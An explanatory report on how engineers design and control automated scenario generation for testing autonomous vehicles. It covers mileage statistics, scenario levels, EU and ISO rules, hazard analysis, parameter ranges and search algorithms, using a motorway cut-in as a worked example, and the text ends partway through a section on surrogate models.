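# Human Control of Automated Scenario Generation for Testing Autonomous Vehicles

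## Scenario-based testing and the decisions people make in it

Scenario-based testing checks whether an autonomous vehicle drives safely by putting it through short, defined traffic situations, mostly in computer simulation, rather than by counting miles driven on the road. Engineers describe a kind of situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Software then varies the details, and a simulator computes how the vehicle responds each time. In *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed one expert at each of nine companies in six countries and found that the method is widely used, alongside testing on tracks and public roads.

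The system being tested is the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving under stated conditions. These conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD), are the roads, weather, speeds and traffic in which the developer designed the ADS to drive. An ODD can be as narrow as one highway in Stockholm in sunny weather, an example given in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021). Testers call the car that the ADS drives the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic.

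### The mileage argument

The obvious way to test a car is to drive it. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, worked out how far one would have to go. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the 32,719 people who died on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. Suppose a fleet of autonomous cars drives without a single death. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, then R = 1 − F is the chance of getting through that mile, and Rⁿ the chance of getting through n miles in a row. A fleet no safer than human drivers could be lucky for a while, so it has to keep going until such luck becomes improbable. For a confidence C of 95%, that means until Rⁿ has fallen to 5%:

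n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years.

That figure is the lowest because it assumes no deaths. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths. It would take 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same hundred cars, to show with 95% confidence that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. More common events require far fewer miles. If no injuries occurred, 3.9 million miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

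Ten years later, there are fleets large enough to try it. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost the distance in the first calculation. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers have in the same areas, or about 3 crashes where the human rate predicts about 58. The figures are the company's own, but they are based on public crash reports that outsiders can check. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an earlier outside count by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found fewer crashes over about 50 million miles. Waymo still publishes no comparison for deaths alone because it has too few miles for a statistically significant one, which fits Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic rather well.

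Waymo's mileage does not settle how to test a car before release. The total combines miles driven by many software versions, and the company uses other methods to evaluate each new version before launch. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, point out that, without further arguments, a developer would have to repeat the whole distance for every slightly modified system. Waymo's comparison also excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about driving on them. Testing on public roads also exposes other people to the failures that testers hope to find.

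Kalra and Paddock reason as if mileage were all anyone knew about the car. A contributor to the System Safety mailing list, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objected that this is unrealistic because nobody develops a vehicle without abundant precautions. The contributor thought it more useful to ask how much the driving adds to the developer's existing confidence. That seems right, and it makes the evidence gathered before the driving more important. But the mileage argument cannot show that simulation provides good evidence. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation and scenario testing among the methods worth developing, and expected uncertainty to remain even with them.

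### From a sentence to a runnable test

Simulation alone would not help much if the simulated car spent its time on empty roads. Nothing happens for long stretches of a typical motorway journey, and Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues (2020) explain in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* that the scenario approach leaves those stretches out. The remaining episodes last, in their experience, around ten seconds. Testers can also drop harmless versions of an episode, such as one in which a car changes lanes far ahead and pulls away. However, a result about one situation does not give the accident rate, and Riedmaier and colleagues count getting from one to the other among the main difficulties of the approach.

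In a motorway cut-in, a slower car moves from the next lane into the ego vehicle's lane, a short distance ahead. A description like this, which gives a traffic situation in words, is called a *functional scenario*. It is one of three levels of description that Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) proposed in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, because safety experts discuss hazards in sentences but a simulator needs a file of numbers.

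A *logical scenario* describes the same situation using parameters with ranges, sometimes with the probability of each value or a condition that links several parameters. "Slower" becomes the condition that the other car's speed is below the ego vehicle's. "A short distance" becomes a range of gaps in metres, and someone has to decide which gaps count as short. A *concrete scenario* has a single value for every parameter and can be run as a test. To make it a complete test case, Menzel and colleagues add the behaviour that engineers expect of the vehicle, so that the result can be judged a pass or a fail.

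Neurohr and Möhlmann give figures for a simpler situation, in which a car runs into an obstacle. Their logical scenario has a lane 3 to 3.75 metres wide, an ego vehicle travelling at 100 to 150 km/h, and both objects between the 80-metre and 100-metre marks, with the car behind the obstacle. In one concrete scenario drawn from it, the car is at 80 metres, the obstacle is at 92 and the speed is 125 km/h, so the car covers the 12 metres in about a third of a second. These values suit their purpose, which was to produce a collision, but the scenario would be nearly worthless as a test of an ADS because no driver could avoid the crash.

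Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario, which is expressed in numbers, never fully captures its functional scenario, which is expressed in words, because nobody can list every relevant parameter. For example, if the engineers who write up the cut-in forget that a lorry may hide the other car until the last moment, no lorry will appear in any test, however many they run.

The vocabulary is not fully settled. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, counts four levels, adding an "abstract" scenario between the functional and the logical. An abstract scenario states only the constraints that matter, in machine-readable form, and leaves everything else open. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "concrete", which can refer to fixed parameter values or to fixed trajectories. The first meaning suits ADS testing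 better, because the test is meant to find out what path the ego vehicle takes.

### The working loop

To test a situation such as the cut-in, the team describes it using regulations, expert knowledge or recorded driving, and sets the parameters and their ranges. The team then starts a search algorithm, a program that chooses the next concrete scenarios based on the results of earlier ones. The algorithm tries to raise or lower the value of an objective function, such as the smallest gap between the two cars in the cut-in. The simulator runs each concrete scenario and records speeds and positions over time. A pass/fail rule, which testers call an oracle, determines from the record whether each run passed. Engineers study the failures, decide what caused them, change the software where the ADS was at fault, and run the tests again. Finally, they report what the results support as part of a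 safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its ODD.

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) set out much the same sequence in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, with the safety requirements coming before the first test. That order is worth keeping, because a team that decides what counts as failure only after seeing the crashes will find it easy to excuse them. Testing can also send the team back to the start of the loop. According to Zhang and colleagues, a dangerous scenario may reveal something that the definition of the ODD overlooked, and a change to the ODD calls for a new search.

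Riedmaier and colleagues distinguish *testing*, which checks the vehicle against its requirements in a finite set of concrete scenarios, from *falsification*, which searches for one concrete scenario in which the vehicle violates them. Neither passing every test nor failing to find a violation proves that the vehicle meets its requirements in the rest of the ODD. A mathematical proof could cover the whole ODD, but in 2020 they judged that such proofs did not yet scale to systems this complex.

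| Step | What people settle | What the algorithm settles |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Which situations matter, and why others do not | At most, candidate situations from recorded traffic |
| Set ranges | The parameters, their limits and any conditions | At most, how often each value occurs in the data |
| Search | The objective function, the search method and the number of runs | Which concrete scenario to run next |
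| Simulate | The simulator, its models, and whether other traffic reacts | How each run unfolds |
| Judge | The pass/fail rule, and the disputed cases | The verdict on each run under that rule |
| Fix | Whether the ADS, the simulator or the rule was at fault, and what to change | Whether the new version passes the old tests |
| Report | What the results support, and when to stop | Totals of runs, failures and coverage |

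The right-hand column covers nearly all of the computing, but the choices in the middle column almost entirely determine what the test results mean. The experts Song and colleagues interviewed described no fixed method for making these choices. Their plans depended on the function under test, the ODD, the available data, the maturity of the system and what each test environment could show. For instance, software simulation may be enough to check a driving decision, but it cannot expose a hardware failure or a physical delay, so the companies still use real components or whole vehicles to test for those.

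### Closed-loop simulation and replay

Whether other traffic reacts, one of the entries in the table, changes what every result means. In closed-loop simulation, the ADS's actions affect what happens next. For example, when a car cuts in, the ego vehicle brakes, the gap widens, the simulated sensors register the wider gap, and the ADS eases off the brake. Models of the other drivers also respond, so the car behind slows down.

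Replay starts from a recording of real traffic. In the simplest form, the ADS processes the recorded sensor data, but its commands have no effect. In a more complex form, the ADS controls the ego vehicle while the other cars repeat their recorded paths. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who mapped 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, use "closed-loop" for any test in which the system's actions affect its own motion and later observations, so this second form would qualify. However, the other cars still cannot react to the ego vehicle, and what happens in a cut-in depends heavily on how other drivers respond.

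Replay is attractive because real people produced the behaviour in it, and several of the companies in Song and colleagues' study replay their logs or build new scenarios from them. But Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that the simulation quickly becomes unrealistic once the ego vehicle leaves its recorded path. If new software brakes for the cut-in earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind still follows its old track at its old speed and runs into the ego vehicle, in a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. The error can also make the ADS look safer than it is. If the driver who cut in swerved back at the last moment because the original car was so close, the replayed car will swerve back whatever the ADS does.

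Closed-loop simulation with reacting traffic removes this fault, but someone has to model the other drivers, and the model may be unrealistic. If the modelled drivers always give way, the ADS will look safer than it is, and if they are reckless, it will fail in ways that would not recur on the road. Lambertenghi and colleagues call these outcomes false confidence and false alarms. They also cite studies in which tests on fixed inputs and tests in a closed loop disagreed about which inputs cause failures, so a team cannot substitute replay for closed-loop testing. Replay is much better suited to questions about what the ADS perceives than to questions about how it negotiates with other drivers.

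### What people miss and what algorithms exploit

People who write test scenarios leave out situations they did not imagine. Neurohr and colleagues note that experts cannot work through all the combinations possible on an open road, and that even a systematic method cannot guarantee a complete list. Some situations arise only after the team has written its scenarios. For example, a new type of vehicle may appear, or human drivers may change their habits once autonomous cars are common.

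Zhang and colleagues trace an unknown dangerous scenario to either a factor that nobody listed or an unexamined combination of listed factors. Search algorithms are good at finding such combinations. A search may find, for example, that a vehicle can handle low sun, a wet road or a cut-in alone but fails when all three occur together. But it cannot find this if low sun is not among its parameters.

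The opposite risk is that the search algorithm optimises an objective function that may not capture what the engineers intended. If the objective is to make the gap in the cut-in as small as possible, the algorithm will tend to put the other car so close that nobody could have stopped, leaving the team with a long list of crashes that reveal little about the ADS. Neurohr and colleagues state that a search guided by a measure of danger can reveal only dangers that the parameters influence and the simulator computes accurately. Where the simulator is wrong, the search may well home in on the error, since a flaw in the simulator can improve the score as easily as a flaw in the car.

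Riedmaier and colleagues advise against relying on a short, fixed list of standard tests for autonomous vehicles, although it would avoid that problem. Developers would tune their cars to the listed scenarios, and the results might no longer correspond to how the cars drive.

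## Setting the situations, parameters and ranges to be tested

A team describes the situations and sets the ranges before any search starts, and European law sets out one way to do this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and Appendix 1 to Part 1 of its Annex III gives principles for deriving scenarios from the ODD. The regulation applies to vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes between hubs and in car parks. It does not cover a private car that drives itself on any motorway, but the method can also be used for such a car. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation in March 2026 but left the appendix unchanged.

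### From the ODD to a list of situations

The appendix divides an ODD into scenery such as the road layout, environmental conditions, dynamic elements such as traffic, and operational constraints. For the cut-in, suppose the developer has designed the ADS for dry motorways in daylight at up to 130 km/h. Engineers list the objects that can appear there, then the events each object can cause. The regulation's sample table lists ten events for other vehicles, including braking, changing lanes, cutting in and cutting out. It also covers animals, debris and stray shopping carts. Restricting the ODD to motorways excludes most pedestrians but not debris.

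Engineers then match each event with the response they expect from the ADS. For a vehicle cutting in, the regulation lists yielding, decelerating, stopping or following the vehicle as examples. The matching also exposes gaps in the requirements, where an event has no expected response.

The result is a set of *nominal* scenarios, the ordinary situations the vehicle will meet in its ODD. The regulation adds *critical* scenarios, which come from extreme conditions or weaknesses in the design, and *failure* scenarios, in which part of the vehicle fails. A cut-in can be any of these. It is nominal if the other car cuts in 50 metres ahead at nearly the same speed, critical if it cuts in 8 metres ahead and brakes hard, and a failure scenario if the ego vehicle's radar has just failed.

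These lists tend to involve too few vehicles. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* reports that the scenarios in the EU regulation mainly involve the ego vehicle and one other road user, and adds vehicles that hide others or block the manoeuvre. If a cut-in test is to include a lorry that hides the other car until the last moment, the lorry must be added when the situations are set.

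### Hazards from expert analysis

A list of objects and events covers what can happen around the vehicle, but not how the ADS might mishandle something ordinary. Khastgir (2021), in *Systems Approach to Scenario Generation for Automated Driving System*, reported interviews with testing experts in six countries, who wanted tests of how a system fails as well as how it works. To find such tests, he used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed in 2004, according to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017). The EU regulation lists STPA as an acceptable method of analysis.

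STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Older methods mostly trace accidents to broken parts, whereas STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks and the trouble lies in how the parts interact, as *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains. Guidance from the University of York divides the method into three steps, which would go like this for the cut-in:

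1. The team names the accident (a collision that injures someone) and the hazard (the ego vehicle is too close to the car ahead to stop). It draws a diagram of who controls what. Sensors feed a tracker, the tracker gives the planner the positions of other vehicles, and the planner commands the brakes.
2. The team takes each command and works out how it could be unsafe. The planner might not brake, might brake for no reason, might brake too early or too late, or might release the brakes too soon. Here the team picks "brakes too late after a cut-in".
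3. The team looks for a way in which this could happen, starting from the planner's internal picture of the road. Suppose that the tracker assigns each vehicle to a lane according to the position of its centre. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move 0.9 metres sideways between the moment its side crosses the lane line and the moment its centre does. If it moves at 2 m/s, this takes 0.45 seconds. If it drifts across at 0.5 m/s, it takes 1.8 seconds, and the planner treats its own lane as clear for all of that time. With the ego vehicle closing at 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by 18 metres before the planner reacts.

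Every component in this account works as specified. The analysis also gives the team a reason to vary the sideways speed and include slow drifts, which few people would have expected to be the dangerous case.

STPA helps less in getting from the second step to the third. Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a doctoral thesis written with Volkswagen, points out that there are countless situations in which a braking command might not be given, and that STPA leaves experts to think of some at random. STPA also does not specify how much detail the diagram needs. Zhu's alternative starts from a recorded drive. Experts divide the drive into phases and list the ways each manoeuvre could go wrong. They then fill in a table of scene elements against ADS functions, looking in each cell for a possible cause.

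In four workshops, 16 developers and test engineers found 122 difficult conditions, such as remnants of yellow lane markings, or a truck that lowers its loading platform onto the road. Eighteen involved one thing hiding another. Zhu argues for the method over STPA on theoretical grounds, without a trial in which teams used both. However, the six experts in the last workshop found only 20 conditions by analysing one scene with the full method, and 43 in a session planned for twenty minutes with the table but no scene. The second session came after they had practised, so the comparison is hardly fair, but it suggests that a team should leave some time for plain brainstorming.

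### Expert knowledge and recorded data

The EU regulation calls all of this the knowledge-based approach. In the data-based approach, engineers identify and classify the situations that occur in recorded driving. The regulation allows either approach for nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Most teams will need both, because the two approaches fail in different ways.

Experts can describe a situation that nobody has recorded, but they are poor at estimating how often drivers cut in leaving a 10-metre gap. Recordings can supply that frequency if the cars drove in the right places and the sensors worked. Zhu gives an example from Volkswagen's test fleet in Hamburg, in which the safety driver had to take over during a left turn. The vehicle's perception system had logged 163 objects, of which three mattered. The others included a huge cyclist and an unrealistically tiny car, and some pedestrians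 were missing. A team that set its ranges by the smallest and largest values in such a log would be basing them on sensor errors.

Under the regulation, the manufacturer must support its assumptions with evidence, such as data collection campaigns, accident records or studies of realistic driving behaviour, but the values used in critical scenarios "shouldn't be limited to values already observed in documented data bases". A manufacturer can meet both requirements if a range can rest on more than one kind of evidence. Suppose that a developer has recorded 5,000 cut-ins, and that no driver braked harder than 5 m/s² afterwards. By the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths per mile, harder braking could still follow as many as one in about 1,700 cut-ins, at 95% confidence, and a large fleet would meet that often. The developer can extend the range to 8 m/s², supporting the values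 above 5 m/s² with evidence of the braking that tyres allow on a dry road instead of records of drivers.

How unlikely an event must be before it can be left out of testing remains a judgement. The regulation's phrase is "reasonably foreseeable". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426 on the Type Approval* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the European Commission's own guidance, places events on a continuum from expected to extremely unlikely. Its example of an extremely unlikely event is a sudden cut-in combined with full braking on a clear, fast road. *Workflows for safety engineers*, from ASAM, a standards body for automotive development and testing, uses almost the same manoeuvre as its worked example of a hazard to simulate. Both positions are defensible. A driver who has just cut in may brake hard for something the ego vehicle cannot see, and a few do it out of spite.

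Ciuffo and colleagues add that a team must consider every reasonably foreseeable situation but need not test them all, so it is important to record what the team sets aside. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), guidance from the French transport ministry's DGITM, recommends including every generated scenario in the risk analysis, even if the analysts then label it "implausible". This is better than deleting such scenarios because a reviewer can still see them and dispute the label.

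### What the ISO standards add

Ciuffo and colleagues offer no method for turning generated scenarios into a catalogue of concrete ones. A family of international standards fills part of this gap.

ISO 34502 describes the process of scenario-based safety evaluation. It groups hazards by whether they disturb the vehicle's perception, the traffic around it or its own motion. *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis* (Khatun, Wagner and colleagues) quotes the standard's definition of a hazardous scenario as one in which harm occurs unless something other than the ADS prevents it. By this definition, the cut-in is still hazardous if the ego vehicle brakes too late and nobody is hurt only because the other driver accelerates away.

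ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, so that two teams that write "heavy rain" are more likely to mean the same thing. ISO 34504 covers how to categorize scenarios, with tags that let a team find every cut-in in a database and see which kinds are missing. ISO 34505 covers evaluating scenarios and developing them into test cases. None of these standards can supply the ranges for a particular vehicle, because those depend on its ODD.

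Nolte and Salem (2025) complain that automated driving has too many standards and regulations, and warn that contradictory definitions of basic terms such as "safety" can do harm. The rules may become somewhat more consistent. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for these systems in June 2026, with a shared method for validating them. The drafting papers listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* include one from January 2026 on identifying scenarios from the ODD.

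### The cut-in in numbers

The team can now turn the cut-in into a logical scenario. The figures below are invented, but they are of a realistic size.

| Parameter | Range | Reason for the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 20 to 36 m/s | 36 m/s is 130 km/h, the top speed in the ODD; traffic slower than 20 m/s is congested and needs its own scenario |
| Closing speed | 0 to 15 m/s | The other car is no faster than the ego vehicle; 15 m/s allows for a car that pulls out from behind a slow lorry |
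| Gap | 5 to 60 m | 5 m is about a car's length; beyond 60 m gentle braking is enough, unless the other car brakes too |
| Lateral speed | 0.5 to 2 m/s | From a slow drift to a swerve |
| Braking after the cut-in | 0 to 8 m/s² | From none to roughly what tyres allow on a dry road |

The team also has to decide when to measure the gap. Here it does so when the side of the other car crosses the lane line. The slowest lane change takes 7 seconds across a lane 3.5 metres wide, and at the highest closing speed the ego vehicle gains 105 metres in that time. If the team measured the gap when the other car first began to move sideways, the ego vehicle would reach that car long before it had finished changing lanes.

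Some combinations of parameter values need a rule to keep them out of the scenario. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the closing speed is 15 m/s, the other car is doing 5 m/s (18 km/h), which is unusually slow for a free-flowing motorway. The team might require the other car to travel at 10 m/s or more and move the slower cases to a separate scenario for queues. A gap of 5 metres at a closing speed of 15 m/s leaves only a third of a second before impact, but it stays in the test space because it could happen. The pass/fail rule therefore has to account for crashes that no driver could avoid.

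Ten values for each of the five parameters make 100,000 concrete scenarios. The rule about slow cars removes 6,000 of them if the values are evenly spaced. At one minute a run, all 100,000 would take about 69 days on one machine or 17 hours on a hundred, so a team could run every scenario. Adding three more parameters (road friction, visibility and the position of a lorry that hides the other car), with ten values each, would raise the total to 100 million. Those runs would take 190 years on one machine and almost two years on a hundred.

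To reduce the number of tests, ASAM recommends a sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary the parameters to find out which ones affect the result, and drop the rest. Varying them one at a time takes few runs but can mislead, since friction, for example, may hardly matter until the other car brakes hard. Engineers can also divide each range into classes. ASAM's example puts visibility of 0 to 50 metres in one class and 50 to 150 metres in the next. Three classes for each of the eight parameters give 6,561 combinations, which take less than five days to run on one machine. But a single value then has to represent a whole class, and behaviour can change within it. Even with ten values per parameter, the gap values tested are about 6 metres apart, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only between 18 and 23 metres.

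### Writing the space down

A scenario language is a programming language for describing a traffic situation in which the author fixes some elements and leaves others open. Two well-known examples are Scenic, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL, an industry standard. A simplified specification of the cut-in, in a notation that borrows from both, might look like this:

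```
scenario cut_in:
    road:   motorway, straight, dry, daylight
    ego:    car, driven by the ADS
    other:  car or motorcycle, starts one lane to the left

    ego_speed      in 20..36 m/s
    closing_speed  in 0..15 m/s
    gap            in 5..60 m      # as other crosses the line
    lateral_speed  in 0.5..2 m/s
    braking        in 0..8 m/s2    # after the cut-in

    other_speed = ego_speed - closing_speed
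    require other_speed >= 10 m/s
```

The engineer alone chooses the first line under the title, which rules out runs on a bend or in the rain. The machine picks the numbers within the five ranges, but the last line excludes the combinations with a very slow car. "Car or motorcycle" comes from a step that ASAM calls generalising, in which the engineer considers whether a truck or a motorcycle could also cause a hazard that somebody described with a car.

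Scenic and OpenSCENARIO DSL treat ranges differently. In Scenic, a range has a probability distribution, so the program draws values at random and discards any draw that breaks a requirement. In OpenSCENARIO DSL, a range defines which values the author allows, and the tool that runs the file may choose any of them. Two tools can therefore produce different tests from the same file and both be correct.

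What the file leaves out also affects the test. The specification above does not mention traffic behind the ego vehicle, so the tool may put none there, and a car that brakes violently for every cut-in will then look safe. Someone has to check a sample of the generated scenarios as well as the code, whether an engineer or a language model wrote the file. *Scenario Description Language for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Khastgir and Jennings) uses two levels of abstraction, which makes review easier because a person can read a description without the detail that the simulator needs.

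### How ranges fail, and who should check them

When a range is too narrow, failures often cluster at its edge. In the cut-in example, suppose that the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 m/s and closing at 15 m/s, and that the other car brakes at 8 m/s² as it crosses the line. The other car stops after about 28 metres. If the ADS needs half a second to react and brakes just as hard, it stops after 99 metres, so it needs a gap of at least 71 metres. Every run with these values ends in a crash, right up to the range's limit of 60 metres, and so would runs with gaps between 60 and 71 metres. The team could extend the range, but in this example it keeps the limit and records that the missing cases combine the highest closing speed with the full braking that Ciuffo and colleagues consider extremely unlikely.

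The lower limit of zero on closing speed also excludes every driver who overtakes, cuts in and then brakes, as in ASAM's example. The gap is growing at the moment of the cut-in, so software that waits for it to shrink may react late. Test results may not reveal this omission, because crashes need not cluster at zero. Testers are more likely to notice it when they compare the ranges with recorded traffic and find cut-ins that fall outside them.

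Impossible combinations can be hard to spot. If the team extends the ODD to snow and adds friction as a parameter independent of braking, some runs will specify braking at 8 m/s², though tyres on snow may allow only about 3 m/s². A crude simulator will apply the full 8 m/s², and the other car will stop faster than any real car could on snow. A better simulator will limit braking to what the snow permits, but the results file will still list the run under 8 m/s². Simulation engineers are best placed to check for this by comparing the requested values with those the simulator recorded, which takes them very little time.

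Running a simulation does not show that a variable is missing from it, so the evidence has to come from outside. Ciuffo and colleagues describe how a newly recorded situation can reveal a missing descriptor when the existing ones cannot express it. A team can look for missing variables deliberately by taking an incident from the road, entering its five values into the logical scenario and running it. If the simulated vehicle copes easily where the real one did not, either the simulator is wrong or the parameters omit something that mattered, such as the lorry.

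Sampling linked variables independently distorts the results even when every range is right. Suppose that half of all recorded cut-ins happen in dense traffic, with short gaps and low closing speeds, and the other half in light traffic, with long gaps and high closing speeds. If the software draws the gap and the closing speed separately, a quarter of its runs will combine a short gap with a high closing speed, which occurs nowhere in the recordings. These runs will produce most of the crashes. Another quarter will combine a long gap with a low closing speed and test almost nothing. Plotting the sampled pairs over the recorded pairs shows the problem. A few runs with short gaps and high closing speeds are still useful, since the regulation warns against stopping at what is already in the database, but the share of crashes they produce would not hold on the road.

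No single reviewer is likely to catch all of this. Analysts who know the traffic data can judge the links between variables, and test drivers know what other motorists actually do. The developers of the ADS know its weaknesses but have a stake in the result. After the workshops, Zhu recommended that safety engineers prepare the analysis and that function developers do most of the searching for difficult conditions. It helps if some reviewers come from outside the group that drew up the list, because reviewers with the same backgrounds would probably overlook the same things. Most of the conditions in Zhu's workshops concerned moving objects or temporary changes to the road, and she thought the experts' backgrounds might be part of the reason. In the EU, the approval authority also examines how the manufacturer identified its scenarios.

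## Choosing the search algorithm and what it is rewarded for

Once the team has set the ranges, software selects which of the possible tests to run. A team could run every test for the cut-in with five parameters at ten values each, but not with eight parameters. The team therefore chooses a search algorithm and writes the objective function that guides it. The objective usually matters more, because even a good algorithm will find the wrong crashes if the objective is badly chosen.

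*Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (2024) defines a search problem by the system under test, the space of inputs, a fitness function (or objective function) and an oracle, which determines whether a test passes or fails. The fitness function and the oracle can give different results. If the objective is a small gap, a cut-in that ends with 30 centimetres between the cars scores very well but still passes. *OpenSBT* (Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues, 2023) presents an open-source framework for such searches. Users have to write both functions by hand because both depend on the scenario.

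### A toy ego vehicle

An ego vehicle simple enough to work out by hand makes it easier to see what different objectives do. This one drives at 30 m/s, reacts 0.5 seconds after the other car crosses the lane line, and then brakes at 6 m/s². The other car holds its speed. If the ego vehicle is closing at v metres per second, it uses up 0.5v metres of the gap before it brakes and v²/12 metres while braking, so it crashes when

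gap < 0.5v + v²/12

Only two of the five parameters matter here, the gap (5 to 60 metres) and the closing speed (0 to 15 m/s). The vehicle needs a gap of 13.3 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s, and 26.3 metres at 15 m/s.

### Random and combinatorial sampling

Random sampling draws each concrete scenario without regard to earlier results. If it samples evenly over the two ranges, about 11% of the scenarios crash the toy vehicle, so a team would see its first crash within a few dozen runs. A mature ADS fails far less often. If it fails in one scenario in a million, the team needs about 3 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. This is the same calculation that gave 275 million miles for road testing.

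Random sampling is still worth doing because the share of random runs that fail is a fair estimate of how much of the test space fails. A search that seeks out failures gives no such estimate unless the team reweights its results. Random runs also provide a baseline, which some sophisticated searches barely beat.

Combinatorial sampling chooses a small set of tests that systematically covers combinations of parameter values. In pairwise testing, the most common form, every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. Eight parameters with three values each make 6,561 combinations, but about fifteen well-chosen tests cover all the pairs. Pairwise testing suits parameters with distinct categories, such as weather, road type and vehicle type, but it can easily miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

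### One generation of an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of concrete scenarios. It scores them, keeps the best, combines values from pairs of them (crossover), changes some values slightly at random (mutation), and starts again with the new population. Each round is called a generation.

If the search minimises the remaining gap between the cars, a simulator would record zero for every crash, whether a scrape or a violent collision. To distinguish between crashes, the score has to continue below zero. Here, a negative score is the number of metres by which the ego vehicle fell short of avoiding the crash. Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*, solve the same problem by switching from distance to half the relative speed at impact.

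| Scenario | Gap (m) | Closing speed (m/s) | Gap needed (m) | Score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 6 | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| B | 25 | 12 | 18.0 | 7.0 |
| C | 13 | 8 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| D | 50 | 14 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| E | 10 | 4 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| F | 30 | 10 | 13.3 | 16.7 |
| Child 1: gap from C, speed from B | 13 | 12 | 18.0 | −5.0 |
| Child 2: gap from E, speed from B | 10 | 12 | 18.0 | −8.0 |
| Child 3: gap from E, speed from C, mutated from 8 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 | −3.3 |

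None of the six original scenarios ends in a crash. The search keeps the best three (C, E and B) and combines them, and all three children crash. Later generations can keep improving the score by shortening the gap or raising the closing speed, until they reach the corner of the test space at 5 metres and 15 m/s. There the gap is 21 metres too short for the ego vehicle to avoid a crash. Even a driver with no reaction time who braked at 8 m/s², roughly the limit on a dry road, would need 14 metres. The search has worked correctly, but the developers learn nothing from its result about how to improve the ADS. Scoring crashes by impact speed leads the search to the same corner.

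Evolutionary search suits problems that have many parameters and simulations that take little enough computation to run thousands of times. It also needs a score that rises gradually as a scenario becomes more dangerous, because a pass-or-fail result doesn't distinguish a near failure from an easy pass.

### Several objectives at once

One remedy is to give the search more than one objective. In a test of automatic emergency braking, Sorokin and colleagues had a pedestrian step out from a hidden position, and varied the pedestrian's speed, the car's speed and the distance between them when the pedestrian started walking. They set the search to minimize the smallest distance between car and pedestrian and to maximize the car's speed when the two were closest. A test counted as critical if the distance reached zero while the car was moving, and 38 of the 500 tests were critical.

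The search algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks scenarios by *dominance* instead of adding the objectives together. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The scenarios that no other scenario dominates form the Pareto front, and the search is designed to spread its population along it.

For the cut-in, the objectives might be a small remaining gap and a low closing speed, to find crashes milder than the one in the corner. The front then contains a scenario for every closing speed from 0 to 15 m/s, but all of them have a gap of exactly 5 metres, because the shortest gap scores best at any closing speed. Those below 5.3 m/s do not crash. The search has moved from the corner along one edge, but the objectives still do not reward it for finding the crashes at 10 or 20 metres. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing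 with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that this kind of search does not adequately cover the failing region, and the toy example supports them. A second objective helps if the team wants to see a trade-off, but it will not map where the vehicle fails.

### Surrogate models and Bayesian optimisation

Some runs take a lot of time or computing power, for instance because they include real components or detailed sensor models. A surrogate model is a fast approximation that predicts a run's score from its parameters. Bayesian optimisation uses a surrogate that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The algorithm starts with a few simulator runs, fits the surrogate to the results, picks the most promising scenario, runs it in the simulator, and refits the surrogate.

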